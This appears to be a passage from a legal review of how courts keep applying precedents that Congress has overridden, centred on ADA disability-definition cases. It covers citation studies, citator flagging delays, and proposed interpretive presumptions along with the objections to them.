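### Widiss's search for the old tests

Widiss, in *Still Kickin' After All These Years* (2015), examined how well the override had worked. Between 2008 and 2012, annual court citations fell from 286 to 131 for *Sutton* and from 303 to 122 for *Toyota*. Citations that the citator Shepard's classed as positive fell more sharply, from 91 to 22 for *Sutton* and from 76 to 11 for *Toyota*, although people were filing more disability cases each year. A wider study by Widiss and Brian Broughman found that citations to overridden decisions usually fall much less. Widiss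 infers that most courts were applying the new law.

She then used Shepard's to find decisions from 2013 to early 2015 that still cited either case, and read many of them. A good number were correct to do so because they concerned events before 2009, cited parts of the old opinions that Congress had left alone, or described the old rule to explain that it had changed. But she also found two kinds of mistakes that she calls unquestionable.

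In some opinions, the court never mentioned the 2008 Act. In *Shaughnessy v. Xerox* (2015), for instance, a federal court in New York still required an impairment to be permanent or long term. Some of the employees in these cases had no lawyer, but both sides had one in *Pleasant v. D&N Electric* (2013), where a Georgia court took treatment into account. Courts made other mistakes in cases against public bodies or under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers federal employees among others. The usual question of whether an override extends to related statutes doesn't arise in either group, because the new definition applies to the whole disability statute and Congress expressly extended it to the Rehabilitation Act.

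In the rest, the court mentioned the new Act and then applied a test that Congress had rejected, most often *Sutton*'s test for people "regarded as" disabled. The judge in *Morgan v. Goodwill* (2013), a Colorado case, quoted the new text, under which it does not matter whether the employer thought the impairment was limiting. He then set out the *Sutton* test as the law in the Tenth Circuit, adding that Congress had superseded *Sutton* "on other grounds". He did not seem to notice that the two passages contradict each other.

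*Young v. UPS* (2014), a Tennessee case unrelated to the Supreme Court's pregnancy decision of the same name, involved a worker who had hit his head and could no longer lift or drive freely. The court relied on *Sutton* and counted the company's compliance with his doctor's restrictions against him. Under the new test, the company's knowledge of his injury would have helped him.

Widiss gives no total for either kind of mistake, and her method could not have produced an error rate. She looked only at decisions citing *Sutton* or *Toyota*, which are the most likely to contain the old tests, and she chose cases that illustrated the confusion well. She also did not read the lawyers' briefs, so she cannot say whether the lawyers or the judges made the mistakes first. She suspects the lawyers, and she cites a survey that supports her. In it, Kevin Barry, Brian East and Marcy Karin found that 62.5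 percent of early complaints with a claim about something other than accommodation did not use the "regarded as" clause, although it had become the easiest way to establish coverage.

### How one court's error becomes another's precedent

The phrase "on other grounds" spread partly through *Baker v. Windsor Republic Doors* (2011). The Sixth Circuit rightly applied *Sutton* in that case because the events occurred before 2009. But it also said that Congress had abrogated *Sutton* on other grounds, when Congress had in fact overridden the "regarded as" test itself. Three years later, in *Wingfield v. Escallate*, an Ohio trial court cited *Baker* as proof that the Sixth Circuit had "retained" the old test, although *Wingfield* concerned events after the amendments took effect.

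The Sixth Circuit itself used the old test again in *Ferrari v. Ford Motor Company* (2016). It applied the correct test in *Babb v. Maryville Anesthesiologists* (2019), a case about a nurse anesthetist with a degenerative eye condition. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Sixth Circuit Confirms Standard for Regarded As Discrimination Under the ADA*, the court reversed a ruling for the employer.

A longer chain of citations ran through the Third Circuit. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2023) traces it to 1995, when the court relied on EEOC guidance that excluded "temporary, non-chronic impairments". The court used the same rule in 2002 and again in *Macfarlan v. Ivy Hill* (2012). The old law governed *Macfarlan* because the employer had dismissed the worker in 2008, but by the time of the decision Congress had criticized the EEOC's regulations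 and the agency had withdrawn them. Because the decision dated from 2012, it was easy to mistake for a reading of the new law. Several trial judges applied it to later events, and in 2019 the Third Circuit quoted it in a footnote to an unpublished opinion.

Andrew Morgan, who worked for a crane company in Pennsylvania, hurt his back on the job in September 2020. His chiropractor restricted his bending and lifting for 48 days, and the company dismissed him before the restrictions ended. The trial judge considered *Macfarlan* an "insurmountable hurdle" and ruled for the company. The Third Circuit reversed that ruling on the back-pain claims in *Morgan v. Allison Crane & Rigging LLC* (2024). Judge McKee wrote that *Macfarlan* should not control claims that arose after the Act took effect, more than 15 years before the decision. The company had conceded on appeal that an impairment lasting less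 than six months can be a disability.

A lawyer who checked whether *Toyota* was still good law would not have found this problem, because the chain began seven years before *Toyota*. Research services may not flag the later decisions in such a chain either. Widiss thought her own search had almost certainly caught only a small share of such cases.

### Porter's count of 976 rulings

Porter (2019), in *Explaining “Not Disabled” Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA*, supplies the error rate that Widiss could not. She looked for every federal ruling on the definition of disability from 2014 through 2018, whether or not it cited *Sutton* or *Toyota*, and found 976. In her judgment, the court wrongly held that the plaintiff was not disabled in 210 of them, or 22 percent. Her main categories overlap and do not account for all 210:

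| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The court cited none of the 2008 changes on actual disability | 54 |
| The court used the old "regarded as" test | 34 |
| The plaintiff never mentioned bodily functions | 34 |
| The plaintiff's complaint had other gaps | 19 |
| The court required a long-term impairment | 8 |
| The court took treatment into account | 8 |
| The court misapplied the rules on bodily functions or on conditions that come and go | 6 |

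Porter attributes the first two groups to ignorance. In *Hamzat v. Pritzker* (2016), a man with permanent leg damage from polio lost because the court relied on pre-2008 cases about people who limp. He had no lawyer, and neither did 25 of the 54 plaintiffs in the first group. Porter assumes that the lawyers in the other cases also failed to cite the new law, but she did not check their briefs.

She blames incompetence for the gaps in the complaints. One man who needed a cane claimed a limit in working, which is hard to prove, when he could have claimed one in walking. These failures are serious, but they have little to do with shadow precedents, since a lawyer can plead a case badly under any statute.

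For the remaining errors she suggests incompetence again or "possibly" animus, meaning hostility to the statute or to the people who use it. Her evidence for animus is thin. A judge in Georgia called it a "puzzling result" that people could win protection without evidence that they were disabled, and the ruling against the plaintiff was not upheld on review. But an Alabama judge showed that a judge can dislike the statute and still apply it, complaining that the new definition made people with asthma or high blood pressure as legally disabled as a paraplegic but letting the plaintiff's claim of disability go forward.

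Porter also noticed that judges were reluctant to rely on the statute and regulations alone, a habit that explains more than animus does. They looked for earlier cases with similar facts, and many of those available were from before 2009. She counted 41 rulings in which the court cited the new law correctly but applied it using old cases, which she identified with Widiss's shadow precedents.

The 88 cases in the first two groups, about 9 percent of the rulings, are the clearest failures to notice the override. That figure is approximate because Porter discusses at least one case under both headings, and a few of her examples date from 2012 or 2013, before her sample begins. She also classified the cases by herself and counted only errors against plaintiffs.

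### Whether courts are getting worse

Early reviews were encouraging. According to the National Council on Disability's *A Promising Start* (2013), plaintiffs established a disability in six of the first seven appeals court decisions under the Act and in more than three-quarters of the trial court decisions. Porter found only seven rulings she thought wrong in her review of the years to 2013. The rise from seven to 210 worried her, but she noted that almost 80 percent of courts still reached the right answer, whereas employers had won 92 percent of cases before the Act.

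The rise is probably smaller than it looks. Few cases about events after January 2009 had reached judgment in the first years, so courts had fewer chances to make mistakes. Widiss also found several clear errors in decisions from 2013, which suggests that Porter's first review missed some. That review covered cases decided under the amendments, and such a search can easily miss decisions that never mention them.

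The problem has at least persisted. Porter (2025), in *Troubling Trends*, reviewed rulings from 2019 through 2023 and again found "way too many courts" misapplying the Act or failing to cite it. Appeals courts are still explaining the basic rules. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Regarded as Discussed with Clarity Rarely Seen Before* (2025) praises a July 2025 Eighth Circuit decision for setting out the "regarded as" test unusually clearly, but notes that the decision added nothing to existing principles.

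### Mistakes and disputes over scope

Widiss and Porter disagree about when a ruling is an error rather than an arguable reading of the law. In *Mastrio v. Eurest Services* (2014), a Connecticut court held that a man who had needed surgery and two months' leave for kidney stones was not disabled, because his condition had been temporary. Porter counts the ruling as an error. Widiss disagrees with it but considers it arguable, because the judge had considered the new Act and Congress had not clearly settled the point. The six-month limit appears only in the exception to the "regarded as" clause. A court can infer from this, as the EEOC does, that no such limit applies to actual disabilities, but Congress did not say so explicitly.

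Widiss's classification was fair in 2015, but there is less room for disagreement now. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind courts in Connecticut, held in 2021 that temporary impairments can qualify as disabilities. The Third Circuit agreed in 2024, listing similar precedents from the First, Fourth, Fifth and Ninth Circuits. A trial judge in any of these circuits who rejects a claim only because the impairment was temporary is now making a plain mistake.

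It is still unsettled how severe a short illness must be to count as a disability. Anderson (2022), in *No Disability If You Recover*, found that in practice courts often decide the question by how long the illness lasts. Some courts also reject "regarded as" claims because an impairment is transitory, without asking whether it is minor. This misreads the statute, because Congress excluded only impairments that are both transitory and minor. The meaning of "minor" is open to dispute, since Congress did not define it.

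Related statutes raise the same difficulty here as in the age cases. Pennsylvania did not amend its disability law after 2008, and several federal trial judges concluded that *Sutton* and *Toyota* still governed claims under it. Iowa's supreme court, facing a similar gap, read its state's law in line with the new federal definition. Widiss prefers Iowa's approach but acknowledges strong arguments for the other. In *Morgan*, the Third Circuit rejected the trial judges' view, noting that Pennsylvania's courts had continued to read the state law together with the federal one.

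### How many errors changed the result

Nobody has counted the cases that would have come out differently under the right test. Widiss thinks many of the employers might have won anyway, because the employee did not meet even the new definition or because the employer had a lawful reason for its actions. She still considers it highly probable that courts wrongly dismissed some claims. Porter believes the court should have found a disability in all 210 of her cases, but some of those plaintiffs would have lost later on other grounds.

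In a few cases the evidence against the employer was strong. In *Hammonds v. Dolgencorp* (2015), managers dismissed a woman while she was on leave to have the batteries in her pacemaker replaced, and they knew she had been in the hospital. The court applied the old test and held that the managers had not regarded her as disabled.

The appeals are the best evidence that the choice of test can matter. Andrew Morgan and the nurse anesthetist in *Babb* both lost before trial, and appeals courts revived their claims after applying the right standard. A revived claim gives a plaintiff only a chance to persuade a jury, and the plaintiff has to appeal to get that chance. Of the 210 plaintiffs in Porter's study, 59 had no lawyer.

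## What citation counts show about overridden decisions

Porter's count of errors covers a single statute that Congress worded unusually clearly, so it cannot show what happens after an ordinary override. Overrides are supposed to let Congress keep control of statutory law. As Widiss pointed out in 2009, that works only if Congress notices the decisions it dislikes and courts follow the override once it has acted. Researchers had good evidence on the first condition. A study of half a century of Supreme Court tax cases found that members of Congress had mentioned about half of the decisions, and that Congress had overridden or codified about 15 percent. Most writers had simply assumed that courts follow overrides.

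In *After the Override*, Broughman and Widiss (2017) counted how often courts cited Supreme Court decisions before and after Congress overrode them.

### Three groups of decisions

The study compares 166 decisions that Congress overrode with 55 that the Supreme Court overruled. Broughman and Widiss took the first group from Eskridge and Christiansen's list of overrides and the second from a public database of the Court's decisions. All the overrides and overrulings happened between 1985 and 2011.

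Courts cite almost every decision less as it gets older, because newer decisions restate the same points. To account for this, Broughman and Widiss added a control group of 141 decisions that neither Congress nor the Court had rejected. They matched these to the rejected decisions by subject, year and several other features.

Broughman and Widiss then used Shepard's, LexisNexis's citator, to count citations to each decision, generally from five years before the override or overruling to ten years after it. The records for the most recent events are shorter because the study was published in 2017, less than ten years after a 2011 override, for example. They checked whether these gaps affected their results.

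When the Supreme Court overrules a decision, its new reading applies at once to every pending case. An override usually applies only to later events, so courts can correctly use the old decision for a few more years. To account for this difference, Broughman and Widiss left out the year of the overruling or override and the two years after it. The general results were the same when they left out more or fewer years.

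### The shadow-precedent score

Shepard's labels each citation according to how the later court treated the decision. Broughman and Widiss added up the citations it classed as positive, neutral or simply "cited by", and subtracted those with a label of "warning", "caution" or "questioned". They called the result net citations. The shadow-precedent score compares a decision's net citations after the event with those before it:

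score = average net citations per year, years 3 to 10 after the event ÷ average net citations per year, the 5 years before it

Suppose that in 2000 Congress overrode a court decision about overtime pay. From 1995 to 1999, an average of 44 opinions a year cited the decision favorably or neutrally and 4 cited it negatively, for a net of 40. From 2003 to 2010, the averages were 34 and 6, for a net of 28. Dividing 28 by 40 gives a score of 0.70. A score of 1 would mean that the override had not changed the decision's standing, and a score of 0 would mean that negative citations had come to equal favorable and neutral ones combined.

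Subtracting the negative citations makes sense, because a judge who writes that Congress has superseded a decision is not relying on it. In the example, total citations fell by only a sixth, from 48 to 40, but the score fell by 30 percent because a larger share of the citations were negative.

Widiss acknowledges in *Communication Breakdown* that the counts do not prove any individual citation wrong. Of the 34 favorable or neutral citations a year, 20 might concern a filing deadline that Congress never changed, and another 10 might come from disputes over events before 2000, which would leave only 4 errors. The count can also miss errors, such as those of judges who followed *Macfarlan* without citing *Toyota*. Widiss relies instead on comparing overridden decisions with overruled ones. Overruled decisions also contain points that survive, so if overrides worked as well as overrulings, citations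 should fall about as far after both.

### Means and medians

They did not fall as far after overrides, although the size of the difference depends on the type of average:

| Group | Decisions | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden by Congress | 166 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Overruled by the Supreme Court | 55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Control | 141 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Overriding a decision hardly affected how often courts cited it when measured by mean scores. Overridden decisions averaged 0.08 below the control group, about a fifth of the 0.39 gap for overruled decisions. The medians show a larger relative effect. The median for overridden decisions was 0.15 below the control group's and 0.15 above that of overruled decisions, so an override had half the effect of an overruling.

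The means are higher than the medians because a ratio has no upper limit. Five decisions with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 2.4 have a median of 0.7 but a mean of 1.0, because one of them became much more popular. The median is therefore a better guide to the typical overridden decision. *Communication Breakdown* describes the citation patterns of overridden and control decisions as "almost indistinguishable", which is fair for the means but too strong for the medians.

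Another weakness of the comparison is that the 55 overruled decisions include constitutional cases, which Congress cannot override, so the 166 overridden decisions include none. News that the Court has overruled a constitutional precedent often reaches the general public, while even lawyers may miss an amendment to the bankruptcy code. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the kind of case rather than whether the Court or Congress rejected the decision.

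### Depth and the regression

One objection is that overrulings may be more thorough than overrides. Congress might change one consequence of a decision and leave the rest in place, whereas the Court might discard all of it. Broughman and Widiss therefore rated each override and overruling on how completely it rejected the earlier decision (depth) and how openly Congress or the Court disapproved of that decision (explicitness).

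Citations fell more after deep rejections than after shallow ones, and more after explicit rejections than after vague ones, whether a court or a legislature did the rejecting. But citations to overruled decisions fell more than citations to overridden ones at every level of depth and at every level of explicitness, so differences in thoroughness do not explain the gap.

The study uses a differences-in-differences regression. To estimate the effect of an override, it takes the change in citations to overridden decisions and subtracts the change in citations to control decisions over the same period. It estimates the effect of an overruling in the same way, then compares the two while holding depth constant. The regression confirmed that citations fall far less after an override than after an overruling.

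This method assumes that, without the override, citations to the overridden decisions would have followed the same pattern as citations to the control group. That assumption may not quite hold, because Congress tends to act against decisions that courts are starting to use widely, as they were doing with *Lorance* before 1991. Citations to such a decision might have kept rising without the override, in which case overrides have more effect than the study suggests.

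### Restorative and updating overrides

Political scientists often describe overrides as a contest between Congress and the courts. On that view, judges should resist most after a restorative override, in which Congress tells them that they got the law wrong. They should have less reason to resist an override that only updates or clarifies a statute, especially since courts sometimes invite such changes.

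Broughman and Widiss found the opposite. Decisions that Congress rejected through restorative overrides averaged 0.70, while those affected by updating overrides averaged 0.94, close to the control group's 0.97. Eskridge and Christiansen classed only about a fifth of the overrides on their list as restorative, so the overall mean of 0.89 mostly reflects updating overrides.

This is useful evidence against deliberate resistance, but part of the difference has an innocent explanation. An updating override may leave most of a decision's reasoning intact, because Congress never thought the court had misread the old statute, so courts can still correctly cite much of the decision. A score of 0.94 is worrying only if Congress changed the points that courts still cite, and we can't tell whether it did from a count of citations to whole decisions.

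### Which parts of a decision survive

Broughman and Widiss addressed this problem with headnotes, the short summaries of individual points of law that publishers attach to a decision. Shepard's records which headnote a later citation concerns. Broughman and Widiss hand-sorted the headnotes from a random selection of the overridden and overruled decisions. Some stated a proposition that the statute or later decision had directly superseded. Others set out the reasoning around that proposition, and the rest dealt with unrelated points.

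*Gilbert* is too old for the sample, but it shows how the sorting works. A headnote saying that an employer may exclude pregnancy from a disability plan would be directly superseded. One saying that a plan is neutral if it covers the same risks for men and women would count as surrounding reasoning. An unrelated headnote might say that courts can discount an agency's guideline if the agency took years to issue it.

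Courts cited the directly superseded propositions noticeably less after Congress overrode a decision, but citations fell much further after the Supreme Court overruled one. The difference between overrides and overrulings therefore can't be explained only by courts citing the parts of old decisions that were not rejected.

After an override, citations to headnotes on the surrounding reasoning fell no more than citations to headnotes on unrelated points, which suggests that courts are about as willing to cite the reasoning as the unrelated points. This result bears most directly on Widiss's argument about rationales, because the judges who used *Gilbert* against breastfeeding mothers were relying on its reasoning.

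The data do not show that this is unique to overrides. The result for overruled decisions was not significantly different, so chance could easily explain any difference between the two. Judges may be slow to give up the reasoning behind any rejected decision, whether Congress or the Court rejected it. But the data do not show that overrides and overrulings are alike in this respect either, because a moderate difference could go undetected in a hand-sorted subset of the cases.

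Courts are sometimes right to cite the rest of an overridden decision's reasoning. If Congress only wanted an exception to a rule, the rule and the reasons for it remain good law. The headnote analysis measures how much of a decision's reasoning courts still use, but deciding how much they should use requires reading the statute and its history.

### Disputes over what counts as an override

The results also depend on which statutes are included in the sample, and scholars disagree about that. Richard Hasen, a law professor who searched mainly congressional committee reports, counted 46 overrides of Supreme Court decisions from 1991 onward. Eskridge and Christiansen counted 120. They also used legislative history but added cases in which a court had said that a statute superseded an earlier decision.

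The two methods find different kinds of override. Widiss compared the lists and found that Hasen had identified 73 percent of the overrides that Eskridge and Christiansen called restorative, but only 18 percent of the rest. Committees usually mention a decision they want to condemn, but when Congress rewrites a whole body of tax or bankruptcy law, it may displace a dozen precedents without listing them, and perhaps without thinking about some of them.

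Hasen and James Buatti wanted to count only overrides that Congress had made consciously. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo rejected that limit in *The Conscious Congress* (2015), although Eskridge's own 1991 definition had required Congress to modify a decision "consciously". Dropping the limit produces a longer list of overrides, which puts their decline later than Hasen did and so affects how one describes the history of relations between Congress and the Court.

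Someone studying conflict between Congress and the Court has good reason to use the narrower definition, which leaves out statutes whose drafters had no particular decision in mind. The broader definition is more useful to a litigant, because new text that contradicts an old decision changes the law whether or not anyone in Congress noticed the contradiction.

Broughman and Widiss used the broader list, which makes overrides look less effective. At the rates Widiss found, about half of the overrides on a list like Hasen's would be restorative, rather than a fifth. If the average scores for the two kinds stayed the same, the overall mean would drop from 0.89 to roughly 0.82, still well above the 0.58 for overruled decisions.

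The broader list may also be biased in the other direction. Eskridge and Christiansen found many of their overrides because a court had noticed them. Both lists probably omit overrides that no committee explained and no court mentioned, and courts are especially likely to keep citing a decision if nobody has noticed that Congress changed the rule.

### Why citators are slow to flag overrides

Lawyers normally check a decision in a citator before they rely on it. The two main American citators are Shepard's and Westlaw's KeyCite. When the Supreme Court overrules a decision, their editors generally add a warning immediately. But according to *Communication Breakdown*, the editors are not expected to work out themselves whether a new statute affects an old decision. They usually wait until a court says that it does.

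Even then, the warning may be weak, because Westlaw gives a decision a red flag, its strongest warning, only if a court at the same level or higher says that the decision is no longer good law. For a Supreme Court decision, that means the Supreme Court itself, which has little reason to return to the subject if an override has settled the dispute. Westlaw's rules make an exception when Congress disapproves of a decision by name in the statute, but Widiss found that the company did not always follow this rule.

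Citation services took more than four years on average to put any flag on an overridden Supreme Court decision, and only about 20 percent of these decisions had a red flag on Westlaw. Many decisions rejected by restorative overrides got a flag within months, but those affected by updating or clarifying overrides often had none for several years, and some never got one. Widiss thinks the delays may be even longer for overridden lower-court decisions, which her research did not cover.

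This arrangement is circular because judges depend on lawyers to tell them about changes in the law, lawyers depend on citators, and citators depend on judges. Someone has to find the override without a flag before anyone else can get a warning. The delay matters because the first lawsuits about events after an override often reach judgment within a few years, so many judges must apply the new text before the citator contains any sign of it.

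Citator flags are less reliable than many lawyers suppose. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) notes that Shepard's and KeyCite rarely agree on how to describe the negative treatment of a decision. It also cites anecdotal evidence that lawyers accept the services' judgments largely without question. Shepard's uses a fixed set of labels, while KeyCite takes its descriptions from the language of later opinions. KeyCite's descriptions can therefore repeat a court's mistake, such as the statement in some disability cases that Congress had superseded *Sutton* "on other grounds".

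In 2018, a librarian, Paul Hellyer, tested three citators on 357 citations to federal appeals court decisions from January 1984. At least one citator had marked each citation as negative. The citators disagreed on whether the treatment was negative for 85 percent of the citations, and they agreed on the kind of negative treatment for only 11 percent. These disagreements affect the study of overrides because Broughman and Widiss used Shepard's labels to calculate net citations. Random errors would blur the differences between the groups without creating them. But if Shepard's editors recognize the language of overruling more readily than the language of override, some of the measured gap comes from the labels.

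### Citators and AI tools since 2020

Widiss checked again in 2019 and found the services' rules had hardly changed and about 20 percent of the overridden decisions still had red flags. She thought the delay before the first flag might have shortened as electronic research improved. In her original data, the average delay was already shorter for overrides enacted after 1987.

Westlaw now offers more kinds of warning. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* describes an icon that appears when a decision relies on an earlier one that is overruled or otherwise invalid. The company uses machine learning to trace a point of law through a line of cases. The icon might have flagged the chain of disability decisions that ran through *Macfarlan*, but only if Westlaw had already recorded that the first decision in the chain was invalid. Legal Current, a Thomson Reuters blog, describes another new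 warning, a red-striped flag for decisions overruled in part. That flag would suit many overridden decisions well if the company also used it for changes made by statute.

Westlaw tracks amendments but displays them on the statute. According to Thomson Reuters, a red flag on a statute can mean that the legislature has amended, repealed or superseded it, while a yellow flag on a case means that the case has some negative history but no court has reversed or overruled it. An overridden decision fits the second description. A lawyer who starts with the case may therefore see only a mild warning, or none, even when the statute carries a clear one.

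LexisNexis (2026) compared Shepard's and KeyCite using 1,000 cases from a search for "admissibility of evidence". Shepard's put some signal on 98.7 percent of the cases and KeyCite flagged 22.7 percent, but both identified bad law at similar rates. The extra signals mostly gave information about cases that were still valid. The company was testing its own product, Shepard's, against a rival's, and a search on one topic cannot show how quickly either service responds to a new statute.

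The legal software company Filevine released a citator built with AI in September 2026 and hopes it will replace those of Westlaw and LexisNexis. For now it has the same limitation as they do. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) explains that the tool covers only case law and that research on statutes will come later. A system that reads every opinion may find a judge's passing remark about an override sooner than human editors would, but it can't detect the override until a judge mentions it. To detect an override on the day it becomes law, a service must compare the new text with the decisions that interpreted the old one. Current language models could probably do much of that work, although Filevine complains that they have also flooded legal practice with invented cases and inaccurate quotations.

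None of this shows whether the average delay is still four years. The improvements are mostly in showing how one court decision affects another, which the older services already did better than showing how a statute affects a decision.

### Barnes's study of disagreement

Better flags would help only judges who do not know about an override. Before Widiss began her work, the political scientist Jeb Barnes had examined the broader question of whether judges agreed with one another about the law after Congress had acted. His sample of 100 overrides in *Overruled?* (2004) included many of lower-court decisions, which Broughman and Widiss left out.

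Courts still disagreed after 49 of the 100 overrides. Judges are not to blame for all of this disagreement, because Congress sometimes leaves part of a question open. But courts also disagreed after 23 of the 68 overrides in which Congress meant to settle the issue, or about a third. This implies that they disagreed after 26 of the other 32.

Barnes's results bear on a long scholarly dispute over how far legal rules constrain judges, though he did not try to settle it. On the legal view, judges try to apply the law in good faith, so a clearer rule should produce more agreement. Behavioralists argue that judges, especially on the Supreme Court, follow their own political preferences and use rules as cover. *Overruled?* explains that the strictest form of this view predicts that overrides will be largely symbolic. Courts reached agreement after two-thirds of the overrides meant to settle a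 question, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction unless the judges happened to share the same preferences.

Agreement among judges is an imperfect measure of whether they follow Congress. Judges may disagree because a new statute is hard to apply to unusual facts, as in Barnes's example of a speed limit that doesn't mention ambulances or police cars. They may also agree on the wrong answer. After 1991, courts almost always kept the *Price Waterhouse* test for age claims, so a study of disagreement would have largely missed one of Widiss's main examples. And because Congress often acts in response to conflicts between courts, disagreement after 49 of 100 overrides could still be less than there was before.

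The two studies thus measure different things. Barnes's method can detect judges interpreting a new statute in conflicting ways even if none of them cites the old decision, while Broughman and Widiss's can detect courts that still cite that decision even if they all agree with each other.

### Ignorance or ideology

Broughman and Widiss conclude that information failure or ambiguity probably explains more of the continued citation than ideological disagreement does. Their best evidence is that courts respond more to restorative overrides, in which the legislature most openly rejects the judges' own work. Citators also flag these overrides fastest. Broughman and Widiss also looked for an effect of judges' ideology and found no sign that it was the main cause.

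The sharp fall in citations to *Sutton* and *Toyota* fits this explanation, because the 2008 override was widely publicized, and many of the opinions that still got the new law wrong never mention the override.

However, the evidence does not show whether judges keep citing overridden decisions because they do not know about the override or because they find it ambiguous. Restorative overrides are better known than others, but they may also be clearer about what Congress rejected. If judges respond to them more because of that clarity, flagging updating overrides faster would achieve less than Widiss hopes. Lower court judges may also know about an override but still follow the old reasoning because they fear reversal. This caution would produce the same citations as ignorance or ideology would.

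Ideology probably matters more in the disputes that reach the Supreme Court. Alito in *Ledbetter* and Thomas in *Gross* both discussed the 1991 Act, so neither overlooked it, and the Court split five to four in both cases. Barnes found more disagreement after overrides in areas of law where the political parties are divided, and Widiss conceded in 2009 that this might make employment discrimination somewhat unusual. An average across 166 decisions, many on technical subjects, could easily hide an ideological effect in a few of them.

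Both explanations can therefore be right about different cases. Ignorance better explains why a trial judge would apply an overridden test without mentioning the amendment, and there are far more trial judges than justices. But ignorance cannot explain why a justice would write a footnote explaining that the amendment does not matter.

A more direct test would track citations to each overridden decision before and after a citator flags it. If ignorance is the main cause, citations should drop once the flag appears, and drop further for a red flag than for a yellow one. Even then, the flag might not have caused the drop. A flag usually appears because a court has announced the change, and other judges may have learned of it from that court's opinion.

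## Proposed rules for courts and legislatures, and the case against them

A judge who sees a warning flag on an overridden decision learns that Congress has intervened, but she still has to decide how to treat the decision's reasoning if her case falls outside the new text. Widiss proposed two rules for that situation in 2009 and later added one for related statutes.

### A presumption and a release

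She starts by presuming that when Congress overrides a court's reading of a statute, it rejects the reading as well as the result. Later courts should then interpret the original and new words together afresh, unless there is evidence that Congress only wanted an exception. She would also let lower courts depart from the overridden reading without waiting for the Supreme Court to withdraw it, although higher courts could still reverse their decisions.

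Suppose a city bans "vehicles" from its park, and a court holds that a child's tricycle is a vehicle because it has wheels and carries a person. The city council amends the ordinance so that "vehicle" does not include a tricycle. A park warden then fines a father for bringing in a stroller. A judge who treats the amendment as an exception will uphold the fine, since a stroller has wheels and carries a person, and the council could have named strollers. Under Widiss's rules, the judge would disregard the court's test and ask what "vehicle" means, given that the council thought the court had read the word too broadly. She could still decide that a motor scooter is a vehicle.

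The most obvious ground for rebutting the presumption is the wording of the override. If the council had written "provided, however, that children may ride tricycles", the standard form of an exception, the judge could reasonably keep the wheels test for everything else. A legislature can remove the doubt by writing the court's general rule into the statute beside the exception. A narrow override is also probably an exception if courts have followed the overridden reading for decades. An exception is less likely if the overridden decision upset settled law, or if it answered a new question and the legislature objected at once. Widiss would also let courts keep more of the old reasoning under statutes like the Sherman Antitrust Act, whose broad wording leaves judges to develop the law case by case. Judges who consult committee reports could look there for evidence either way.

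Neither rule applies to a court's interpretation of the Constitution, or to parts of a decision unrelated to the override. *Price Waterhouse* would therefore still bind lower courts on sex stereotyping. Other rules of interpretation would still apply, including the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

The presumption for related statutes came after *Gross*. As *Communication Breakdown* summarizes it, courts should interpret similar wording in other statutes consistently with the override if the existing words can reasonably have that meaning.

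### What would change for breastfeeding and age claims

Alicia Martinez would have had a much better case against MSNBC. Judge Kaplan would have had to set aside *Gilbert*'s comparison and decide whether "because of sex" covers a condition that only women have. Widiss thinks a court would probably say it does, because Congress had endorsed the *Gilbert* dissents. Martinez could then have pursued her claims about the remarks and the demotion. Widiss does not contend that Title VII would require employers to give nursing mothers extra breaks. The question of contraception would remain open, because a judge could see its exclusion either as discrimination based on potential pregnancy or as a denial that affects both sexes.

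At least one court has reasoned in this way about menstruation. In *Coleman v. Bobby Dodd Institute* (2017), a Georgia woman lost her job after heavy bleeding soiled company property. The federal trial court reviewed Congress's rejection of *Gilbert* and found a "non-frivolous argument" that an employer may not treat a uniquely feminine condition worse than similar conditions that affect both sexes. But it also suggested that the woman would have to identify a man the employer had treated better, which is close to what Kaplan had demanded of Martinez. Widiss, in *Menstruation Discrimination and the Problem of Shadow Precedents*, welcomes the first point but rejects the second. She advises lawyers to argue that such treatment is sex discrimination in itself, not only discrimination over a medical condition related to pregnancy. A ruling on the medical ground might not help students, because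 the federal regulations on sex discrimination in education, as they stood in 2021, mentioned pregnancy and childbirth but not related medical conditions.

Age claims show why the later presumption was necessary. In *Gross*, the Supreme Court did interpret "because of" afresh, and it chose the stricter but-for test. The 2009 rules would not have prevented this, because Widiss had written that courts could legitimately borrow the motivating-factor standard for other statutes, not that they must. Under the later presumption, the Court would have had to start from the meaning Congress preferred and depart from it only if the age statute's words could not reasonably bear it. Four justices had given the same words that meaning in 1989. That reading would be harder to defend today, because the Court said in *Bostock* that "because of" means but-for causation even in Title VII.

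The presumption would also leave the question of remedies open. The 1991 Act allows an employer to be held liable without owing damages, but the clause that creates this rule applies only to Title VII, and a court could not find the same rule in the words "because of". The court would have to decide whether an employer that would have dismissed an older worker anyway escapes liability completely or only avoids paying damages.

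### Objections from text and compromise

Textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words a legislature enacted and not its unstated purposes, have good reasons to resist these proposals. Both houses of Congress and the president have to agree on the text of a statute, and the text is all they agree on. In 1978 they added a definition to Title VII but did not enact the *Gilbert* dissents, and the committee members who praised those dissents could not speak for everyone who voted. Justice Thomas took this textualist approach in his *CBOCS* dissent.

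Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, gives a deeper reason for doubt. He argues that textualists and the school they tried to replace are both skeptical that legislatures have specific intentions on the questions that trouble judges, and that they disagree only about what judges should do instead. If he is right, nobody can discover whether Congress in 1978 rejected *Gilbert*'s reasoning as applied to breastfeeding, and any presumption about it is a policy choice. Widiss argues that a Congress that passes an override is far more likely than not to want the old interpretation gone, but she concedes in a footnote that her rule may rest on a fiction about what one Congress can know of another's intentions. She reasons that judges have to follow someone's signals, and that in a system of legislative supremacy they should follow the legislature's.

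She has a better answer to the argument from text: Congress never enacted *Gilbert*'s comparison either. A textualist who sets that comparison aside and reads "because of sex" alongside the 1978 definition is still following textualism, and need not consult a committee report. This answer is convincing for Title VII, which Congress amended, but much less so for related statutes. A judge who applied it to the age discrimination statute would give that statute a meaning that Congress has written only into Title VII.

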